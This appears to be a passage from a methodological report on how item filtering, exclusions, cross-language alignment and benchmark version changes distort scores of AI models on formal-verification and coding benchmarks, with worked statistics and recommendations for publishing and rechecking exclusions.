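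Filtering may also favor models from the same families as the filter models. A new GPT model might more easily solve the kinds of tasks that GPT-4o solved. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, checks for this by comparing 15 models from the five families used in its filtering with three general-purpose models from other families.

Drift-Bench allows the same comparison. On the database and operating-system tasks, the four models from the companies behind the filter models average 81.0%, and the three from other companies average 88.3%. On the service tasks, the averages are 63.6% and 77.8%. These scores show no advantage for models from the same companies as the filter models, but the test is weak because the models from other companies may simply be better.

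Strelbytska and colleagues used a filter tied more closely to one model family. They translated statements about distributed systems into Verus and had a system built on Anthropic's Opus try to prove them. It proved 3,094 of the 5,160 usable translations from one of their two methods. They then chose 40 evaluation tasks from those known to be provable, and Opus 5 solved all 40. That result isn't surprising, since Opus had already proved tasks like these during selection. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro also solved all 40, which shows that the tasks don't suit only one family.

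The other 2,066 translations include true but difficult statements, which have a meaningful q, and false statements, which don't because no model could prove them. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't reliably distinguish the two.

Filtering in the opposite direction lowers the filter model's score, but the retained items can still be much easier for another model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions that had to be hard to answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of the retained items this way. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, answered 51.5%.

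Exclusions can change every score without changing the ranking. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* gives an example from drug research, where an eligibility rule had left out some of the negative cases. Every model did worse on the excluded cases, but the two trained models stayed in the same order. The paper also describes how Zheng and Yang rebuilt benchmarks from the items on which different model families behaved most alike. Overall rankings remained similar, but nearly tied models from different families changed places more often than they did with comparable random selections of items. Success filters are therefore riskiest when the models' scores are close.

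### What confidence intervals leave out

A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary because the benchmark contains a limited number of items. Xie and colleagues give a 95% interval of 11.7% to 16.0% for GPT-5.5's proof score. They calculated it by simulating 20,000 new sets of 1,006 results, each with the same underlying success rate. The usual formula gives the same answer. The standard error is

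√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.138 × 0.862/1,006) = 1.1 percentage points,

and the interval extends about two standard errors on each side.

This interval applies only to other sets of problems that would pass the same filter, not to the problems the filter removed. The reweighted score of 10.1% lies outside it, so the change in the difficulty mix alone moved the score by more than the reported margin of error.

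Adding more problems through the same filter wouldn't fix this. If VeriContest were four times as large, the interval would be half as wide, but the benchmark would still contain too many easy problems, so its score would be no closer to the score on the original pool.

Verus-Bench shows the same contrast. AutoVerus solved 137 of its 150 tasks, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 86% to 95%. Counting the 42 difficult tasks that were excluded as failures lowers the score to 71.4%, far below that interval.

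Intervals can leave out other kinds of variation. The VeriContest interval doesn't include differences between repeated runs of the same model. In Drift-Bench, the figure after each plus-or-minus sign combines variation between three runs with differences between types of task. GPT-5.2 scores 91.0% ± 8.4 points, and the 8.4 is large partly because database and operating-system tasks have different scores. The 8.4 points aren't a margin of error for the average, and they don't cover the tasks that failed the two-of-three rule.

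The evaluator can turn part of the selection problem into ordinary sampling error by testing a random sample of the excluded items. Suppose someone prepared 50 of the 354 VeriContest problems that ran out of time, confirmed that their specifications and programs were correct, and gave them to GPT-5.5. If it proved five, q would be about 10%. The score on all 1,360 attempted problems would then be

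0.74 × 13.8% + 0.26 × 10% = 12.8%,

with a margin of about 2.7 points. Without the sample, the same score could be anywhere from 10.2% to 36.3%.

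## Comparing scores across languages

Filtering usually removes different items for each language, so the scores for two languages can cover different tasks even if both sets of items came from the same benchmark. Suppose an evaluator ports ten Python items to Swift and Rust and tests one model on them. Items 1 and 2 are infeasible in Rust, and items 9 and 10 are infeasible in Swift.

| Items | Swift | Rust |
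|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Both pass | Excluded |
| 3, 4, 5 | All pass | All pass |
| 6 | Fails | Passes |
| 7, 8 | Both fail | Both fail |
| 9, 10 | Excluded | Both fail |

The model scores 62.5% in Swift (5 of 8) and 50% in Rust (4 of 8). On the six items the languages share, it scores 50% in Swift and 67% in Rust. The order reverses because the model solves both Swift-only items and fails both Rust-only items.

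Differences between items are only one possible cause of a score gap between languages. The model's training data may include far more code in one language. One language may also have stricter rules, or its checker may automate more of the proof, as Dafny's solver does compared with Lean. Using only shared items removes the differences between items, provided each item specifies the same task in both languages.

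### The vericoding rates by source

Bursuc and colleagues report that at least one of nine models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to the proof work each language requires and the feedback the model receives. The best single model in each language scored lower, with 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

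The 27% success rate for Lean excludes FVAPPS, which has no Dafny or Verus version and accounts for 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the benchmark's checks. Bursuc and colleagues reported FVAPPS separately because its specifications are weaker. Its success rate was 41.8%, and including it would raise the Lean rate to about 36%.

The three headline rates therefore cover the same eight sources:

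| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumPy Triple | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Verina | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| NumPy Simple | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| Published total | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Total with the same mix of sources | 80.3% | 44.3% | 26.2% |

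The last row is a new calculation that weights each source by its number of Verus tasks. The rates hardly change, so the mix of sources explains almost none of the gap. The reweighting doesn't cause Dafny's small drop either, since Dafny's results by source already average about 80% without it.

Dafny scores highest on every source, but the order of Verus and Lean is much less certain. Lean scores higher than Verus on two sources and almost the same on two more. More than half of Verus's overall lead comes from NumPy Triple, a set of array tasks whose Lean specifications rely on a feature that was new at the time. Without that source, Verus scores about 40% and Lean about 33%.

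Two tasks from the same source can also have very different specifications. *AlgoVeri* gives the example of a vericoding task on the longest increasing subsequence. The program must find the length of the longest series of rising values in a list, where the values needn't be next to each other. For [3, 1, 2, 5], the answer is 3. The Dafny and Verus specifications require only a result between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean specification requires the right answer.

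Faults can also make a task harder in one language. In Lean, 49 of the 62 BigNum tasks (arithmetic on very large numbers) contain an unfinished definition. We can't tell from the rates by source how many tasks differ in such ways, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the languages themselves.

### The same Lean tasks with a different test setup

Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts at most of the tasks and showed it the error messages after each failure. They point out that this may not suit Lean well, because a person writing a Lean proof can see what remains to be proved at every step.

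*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on the 423 Lean tasks from BigNum, Verina and VerifiedCogen. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with five attempts and no reasoning before the answer. Yao then let it reason, continue from its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with fifty.

The nine models in the original study together solved about 85% of the Dafny tasks from those three sources. Yao didn't test Dafny, so the 95.0% doesn't show that models now do better in Lean than in Dafny. But the low Lean rate was clearly due in large part to the test setup.

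The checker's automation also affects scores. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that combining automatic solvers with interactive proofs in Lean raised success on Verina from 15% to 55% at small budgets. The program that runs the model can also have a large effect. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 of 100 Lean tasks when run through OpenCode and all 100 when run through Codex. Evaluators comparing languages should therefore publish the setup for each one, including the number of attempts and the tools available. Using the same setup for every language is a sensible start, but it may still suit one language better than another.

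### AlgoVeri's 77 aligned algorithms

AlgoVeri removes most of the differences between items. It contains 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, including sorting, balanced trees and network flow. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications by hand and matched the meaning of every precondition, postcondition and helper definition across the three languages.

For the longest increasing subsequence problem, all three specifications define a valid subsequence the same way and require that one of the returned length exist and that none be longer. For searching a sorted list, all three limit the list to 2,147,483,647 elements, although Dafny and Lean don't need the limit.

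For some of the hardest specifications, the team also proved in Lean that each part could be satisfied and that removing any part would allow unintended results. These proofs don't cover the match between languages, which depends on the experts' review.

Because a specification doesn't determine the algorithm, a language model reviewed each verified program for cheating and for use of the requested one. This table gives the number of tasks, out of 77, that four of the seven models solved after that review:

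| Model | Runs and repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 run, 8 rounds | 33 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 run, 15 rounds | 31 | 19 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 runs, 15 rounds | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 runs, 15 rounds | 22 | 8 | 11 |

Dafny still leads after the alignment for six of the seven models. The exception is Devstral 2, which averaged 6.1% in Dafny and 7.3% in Verus in single runs. The order of Verus and Lean depends on the model, so AlgoVeri doesn't support a general ranking of those two.

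The order also depends on the review. GPT-5.3 Codex had 18 verified programs in Lean and 11 in Verus before the reviewing model rejected half of the Lean programs and two of the Verus ones, leaving nine in each. A reviewer that was stricter in one language could create a gap by itself.

Several differences remain after the specifications match. Verus requires overflow proofs and enforces Rust's memory rules, and Lean leaves more of the proof to the model. The shared definitions also avoid recursion, which the team acknowledges may make the Lean specifications unidiomatic and harder to work with.

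Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes reflect these differences. In Dafny, the model fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the proofs. In Verus, such errors continued through all 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited theorems that don't exist.

An evaluator shouldn't try to remove all of these differences, since they are part of working in each language. AlgoVeri's results are best read as showing how hard it is to meet the same specification with each tool. They apply only to models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may narrow the gaps.

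### Equivalent tests in 14 languages

Items are easier to align across languages when the checker runs tests. In *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024) aligned HumanEval's problems across 14 programming languages in a benchmark called PolyHumanEval. They recorded each problem's function signature and test cases once, using data types defined for all 14 languages, and a program generated the tests for each language from that record. They also wrote solutions by hand for all 164 problems in every language, 2,296 in total, and confirmed that each passed its tests.

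Every language's version includes every problem, even those that MultiPL-E's translators can't handle, so some items have to change. For example, no JavaScript function can pass the original tests for problem 92, so the JavaScript version must differ.

Tao and colleagues tested whether models could translate a working program from one language to another. CodeLlama-13B produced correct Python 86.0% of the time and correct Rust 58.9% of the time, averaged over the 13 other source languages. The problems are the same in every language, so they can't explain the gap. Tao and colleagues suggest that Rust's strict memory rules are the reason.

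StarCoderBase-15B succeeded 34.2% of the time when translating Python into Swift, while CodeLlama-13B succeeded 62.2% of the time. The two models were much closer in JavaScript, at 67.7% and 72.6%. StarCoderBase's training data contained no Swift, so its low score reflects the model more than the language. Testing several models helps an evaluator tell a difficult language from one that was scarce in a particular model's training data.

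### Reporting each language's own set, the common set or both

A score on a language's own set uses every valid item, so it is the better guide for choosing a model for that language. The set can also include items that have no counterpart in other languages, such as M-IFEval's instructions about Japanese scripts. But the difference between two languages' scores on their own sets reflects differences in the items as well as in the language.

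An evaluator can subtract one language's score from another's if both are computed on the common set, the items kept in every language, but this set shrinks as the evaluator adds languages. If 14 languages each lost a random 5% of the items, only 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, would remain in all of them. In practice, languages tend to lose some of the same items, so the common set is usually larger than that. IndicIFEval's 14 languages share 321 prompts, although each kept at least 440. A common set for the vericoding benchmark would have at most 2,166 tasks, the number in Verus.

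The most restrictive language has the most influence on which problems remain in the common set. Suppose an evaluator compares Java, C++ and Verus on the LeetCode problems that Xie and colleagues screened for VeriContest. Java and C++ can express most of them, but Verus would limit the common set to the 722 with verified references, and half of those problems are easy. The Java and C++ scores would then provide little information about performance on harder problems, even though those problems were valid in both languages.

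Choosing a format that every language supports, as Multi-LCB does with text input and output, can avoid this loss.

Reporting both scores is the best default. It needs no extra model runs, because the common set is part of each language's own set. In the Swift and Rust example, the evaluator would report 62.5% for Swift and 50% for Rust on each language's own items, and 50% for Swift and 67% for Rust on the six shared items. A reader could then see that the excluded items account for the reversal.

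The evaluator can also compare many languages two at a time, using all the items that each pair shares. This keeps more items but prevents a single ranking. If Rust scores higher than Swift on one set of items and Swift scores higher than Go on another, Rust may still score lower than Go on the items that Rust and Go share.

### Comparing two models item by item

Score differences on a small common set can easily be due to chance. When two models have attempted the same items, the evaluator can check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model solved and the other didn't, because the rest provide no evidence about which model is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes in its comparison of two models on Yiddish that this pairing also controls for item difficulty.

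*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with invented results for two methods on 20 items. The same numbers work for two models:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 7 | 8 |
| Model A wrong | 1 | 4 |

Model A scores 75% (15 of 20) and model B scores 40% (8 of 20). They differ on nine items, and A wins eight of them. If the models were equally good, each of the nine would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would be

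p = 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039.

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the lead is unlikely to be chance alone.

The two scores aren't enough to calculate p. Scores of 75% and 40% on 20 items could also come from other patterns:

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0.14 |

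The evaluator therefore needs the result for every item.

A paired test also needs fewer items, which helps when the set is small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of scores from a public leaderboard and found that the usual formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. Even the paired test could not reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions.

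The same test can compare one model's results in two languages. In the Swift and Rust example, only item 6 has different results, so p is 1 and the six shared items provide no real evidence that the model is better at Rust. AlgoVeri's larger gaps are much stronger evidence. Gemini 3 Flash solved 31 tasks in Dafny and 6 in Lean. Even if it solved no task in both languages, the least favorable case for Dafny, p would be below 0.0001. GPT-OSS-120B solved 11 tasks in Lean and 8 in Verus, a difference that isn't significant however many tasks it solved in both.

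Testing the gap between two models separately in each language can be misleading. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), GPT-4o-mini led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 14.3 points on German questions with incomplete background information, but the lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A significant lead on the English versions wouldn't have shown that the gap was larger in English, because the German result is too uncertain. To test that, the evaluator should calculate the difference between the models on each question in each language, then compare the English and German differences across the shared questions.

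McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the number of gaps too small to detect reliably rose from four to six. Near-duplicate items cause a similar problem. Bursuc and colleagues made the 62 BigNum tasks by combining 13 functions, so a model that can't handle one function may fail several tasks at once. The evaluator should group related tasks before testing, because otherwise the p-value will overstate the evidence.

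## Publishing the exclusions and rechecking them

Readers can put bounds on a filtered score, or work out a common set of items, only if they know which items the evaluator removed. They need a list of the excluded items with a reason for each, an attrition table, and the exclusion rule with the date the evaluator fixed it. They also need the tool versions, the time allowed per item, and some idea of who made the decisions.

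An attrition table should count the losses at each stage by reason, as VeriContest's does, since a single acceptance rate is much less useful. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected 678 candidate tasks by hand and kept 187, or 27.6%. They list five criteria, such as a clear specification and good test coverage, with typical failures for each, but give no counts. They sent some failed tasks back for repair and discarded others. A reader can't tell how many of the other 491 were unclear, too easy or badly tested, or whether a repaired task counts twice.

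### A record for one excluded item

Unverifiable items need the fullest records, because the label depends on tools and time. Here is a record for an invented scheduling problem in a port to Verus:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | scheduling-017, version 1.0 of the set |
| Label and stage | Unverifiable, removed after proof attempts |
| Reason | No proof that the greedy program always finds the best schedule |
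| Other evidence | The program passes all 60 tests, and two reviewers accepted the specification |
| Tools | Verus release of August 3, 2026, and the exact name of the proof-writing model |
| Budget | 40 minutes, 12 attempts |
| Rule | Rule 4, fixed on July 1, 2026, seven weeks before the first model run |
| Decided by | Two reviewers who worked on none of the tested systems |
| Saved files | Specification, program, last failed proof, error messages |
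| Recheck | At each new Verus release, or when a stronger model appears |

The saved files let someone retry the proof later without starting again. Other labels need less evidence. For HumanEval problem 92, the evidence is the argument that 3 and 3.0 are the same value in JavaScript, and no time budget applies. For a defective item, the most useful evidence is a counterexample that anyone can check.

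### Safeguards against convenient filtering

An evaluator who filters items after seeing the scores can, in good faith, find good reasons to remove ones that a favored model failed. Setting the rule before running any model prevents this, and posting it in a public repository lets others check when it was posted. If a fault turns up later, the evaluator should correct it for every model and report the scores before and after the correction.

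Sometimes the tested system itself changes the items. *Aleph prover* describes Logical Intelligence's runs of its system, Aleph, on PutnamBench, a set of theorems from the Putnam competition. Aleph had both the Lean statement and the English original of each problem, and it corrected errors in 27 Lean statements while working on the proofs. The company sent its results to the benchmark's maintainers for verification. Even if all the corrections are good, earlier systems had presumably attempted the uncorrected statements, so a fair comparison would leave out those 27 problems or rerun every system on them.

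Separating the people who build the item set from those who build the tested system makes it harder to choose tasks that suit the system. Yang and colleagues divided their team early, and nobody who designed AutoVerus set up the Verus-Bench tasks from MBPP and CloverBench. Those are 89 of the 150 tasks. The other 61 lack that guarantee, so it is worth scoring the two groups separately:

| Tasks | AutoVerus | Baseline | Gap |
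|---|---|---|---|
| 89 tasks from a separate team | 79 (88.8%) | 51 (57.3%) | 31.5 points |
| Other 61 tasks | 58 (95.1%) | 16 (26.2%) | 68.9 points |

These scores were calculated for this report from the published counts for each source. AutoVerus's lead is more than twice as large on the tasks without the separation. Most of those tasks come from Diffy, which concentrates on loop invariants, and AutoVerus has several agents for writing and refining those, so the larger lead isn't evidence of bias. Still, a skeptical reader has better reason to trust the 31.5-point gap.

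Having two people review each item independently protects against one person's mistakes or unusual strictness. The reviewers should write down their judgments before they talk, since agreement reached after a discussion doesn't show how many items were doubtful.

Releasing the excluded items, as the vericoding benchmark does in its "issues" folders, lets other people find the valid ones among them. Bursuc and colleagues also published the outcomes of 55,397 experiments and a list that links all 12,504 tasks to their sources, so anyone can recalculate a score after removing a task. However, models may have trained on a published exclusion by the time someone restores it.

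### Why exclusions expire

An exclusion can become unnecessary when a library grows. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks, including ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate theorems. When ProofNet first appeared, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had no definition of a "perfect set" (a kind of closed set in topology), so the benchmark's builders wrote their own. Mathlib has since added a definition, and a later version of ProofNet uses it. An evaluator who had excluded a theorem about perfect sets because the definition was missing could now restore it.

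Updates can also break items that were fine. New Lean versions arrive within months of each other, and a benchmark written for one may not compile on the next. Models can also rely on old lemmas. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Ax-Prover* that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on April 30, 2025, used a lemma that Mathlib had marked as outdated on March 3. Once Mathlib removes such a lemma, proofs that use it fail even when the mathematics is right.

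A bug fix can invalidate the evidence that an item is feasible. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?` could report success without producing a verified proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues connect this bug to at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. Anyone who had kept an item because of such a proof would have to recheck that item.

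### PutnamBench at 640, 660 and 672 problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues released PutnamBench in July 2024 with 640 Lean problems, and Tsoukalas (2024) invited users to report faulty ones. The Lean set has since grown to 672. The reference list of *h1* (2026), which describes another theorem-proving system, gives Aleph's results by date:

| Date | Solved | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2025 | 500 | 660 | 75.8% |
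| December 22, 2025 | 637 | 672 | 94.8% |
| January 6, 2026 | 668 | 672 | 99.4% |
| August 25, 2026 | 672 | 672 | 100% |

The 12 added problems explain almost none of the rise in December. Even if Aleph solved all 12, it must have solved at least 625 of the other 660, or 94.7%. The spending limit is a more likely cause. Logical Intelligence first allowed $100 per problem, then $300 for each problem still unsolved, and later $1,000. The later scores therefore combine runs with different budgets.

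Mixed totals are harder to notice. Breen and colleagues used the 660-problem version, but their comparison table lists another system, Hilbert, at 72% for 462 solved problems. Since 462 of 660 is 70%, the listed percentage fits an earlier, smaller version. The project page by Tsoukalas and colleagues also mixes versions, giving 672 Lean problems in one passage and 640 in another, and both 412 and 417 for Coq.

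The statements can change as well as the total. *Maestro* (2026) presents a system that disproved two PutnamBench theorems, one of them from the 2017 competition. The original problem defines a function f by an infinite sum, and the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version has `f 1/2`, without parentheses, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The sum for f(1) diverges, and Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0. The expression therefore equals 0, which is rational, so the theorem is false. No system can prove a false theorem, so Aleph's perfect score must refer to different versions of these two statements.

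### Auditing items with language models

Rechecking every item by hand after each update is slow, and models can do a first pass. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard to audit benchmarks that score answers by running code. It sorts defects into four classes with 14 subclasses:

| Class | Subclasses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | The reference program calculates the wrong deforestation rate |
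| Checker | 5 | The prompt asks for chemical structures written as text, but the checker looks for drug names |
| Prompt | 3 | The prompt names one data file, but the reference reads another |
| Environment | 3 | A required software package is missing |

For each task, BenchGuard gives a model the prompt, the reference program, the checker and a description of the software environment in one request. It instructs the model to go through these parts in order and look for contradictions between them. The model then merges reports that a single fix would resolve, and splits a report if fixing one part would leave the other unresolved. Each report includes lines of code as evidence, a severity and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops reports with a confidence below 0.3.

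Tu and colleagues compared the reports with human judgment on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, fixing 24 separate issues. Five models audited all 50:

| Auditor | Issues found exactly | Found at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| At least three of the five models | 11 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Any of the five models | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

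Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the five auditors, also judged whether a report and an expert's fix described the same issue. When two of the other auditors judged instead, the number of exact matches fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

Precision is less certain, because a report that matches no expert revision may still be right. On the 17 revised tasks, 23–47% of each model's reports matched an expert revision exactly, and 56–83% matched at least partly. Across all 50 tasks, the models made 383 reports, counting repeats, and 272 matched no expert revision. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 and judged 24 to be strong suspects, which pointed to problems in five tasks. In one of these tasks, all five models reported that the reference program silently drops two samples, which the experts had missed.

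The 111 matches and 24 strong suspects make up 135 of the 383 reports, so only about 35% pointed to a known or probable defect. Many of the rest were generic complaints about scoring or objections to defensible scientific choices. An evaluator who excluded every reported item would throw away many valid items.

The audit cost $14.38 for all five models, or about 29 cents per task, and took less than 12 minutes. Sorting the unmatched reports took under an hour. At that price, an evaluator can repeat the audit for every release, as long as a person reviews the reports before anyone changes an item.

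BenchGuard also found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had been through several rounds of human review. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Both tests used scientific programming tasks, so the rates may be different for a port to Rust or Lean. A model that only reads a formal specification is also likely to miss faults that the agents in the CLEVER audit exposed by attempting proofs. For a port, it would make sense to also give the auditor the original item so it can check for translation errors.

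### Updating old scores when the item set changes

Every published set needs a version number, and the old versions should stay available. The number of items alone doesn't identify a version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on an early and a later copy of one miniF2F port, each with 488 problems, and proved 13 faults in the early copy and 6 in the later one.

What to do with the old scores depends on what changed:

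| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Removed items | Recalculate from the stored result for each item |
| Added items | Run the old models on the new items |
| Corrected checker | Score the saved answers again |
| Corrected prompt, specification or theorem | Run the old models again on those items |
| New tool or library version | Recheck the references and saved answers, then rerun models where the update broke an answer |

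Old scores are easiest to correct when items are removed. The maintainers of arXivLean, another benchmark of Lean theorems, removed two statements after Maestro disproved them. Nobody could have proved either statement, so the number of successes in each old score stays the same and the denominator drops by two.

Added items require new runs. If an old model is no longer available, the evaluator can instead give a range for its score, from failing every added item to solving them all. For example, Breen and colleagues' system solved 92 of 660 PutnamBench problems. If the statements of those 660 problems had stayed the same, its score on the 672-problem version would be between 13.7% (92 solved) and 15.5% (104 solved).

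Models need to be rerun on corrected items because corrections can raise or lower scores. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 theorems that had been impossible to prove, two models that had solved none of them solved three and two, respectively. In ProofNet, scores fell after statements that had been too weak were strengthened. Repairs to ScienceAgentBench moved scores in both directions. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while the score of a further-trained version on a different measure fell from 43.1% to 41.2%.

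### Questions to ask about a filtered score

- What was the exclusion rule, and did the evaluator fix it before running any model?
- How many items did each stage remove, counting from the original benchmark?
- Can anyone look up each excluded item and the reason for it?
- Which exclusions rest on an argument about the language, and which rest only on failed attempts?
- What tools, versions and time limits did those attempts use?
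- Did anyone who built a tested system also choose, correct or remove items?
- Would the conclusion still hold if the leading model failed all the unverifiable items and its rival solved them?
- Do all the scores in the comparison use the same version of the set?
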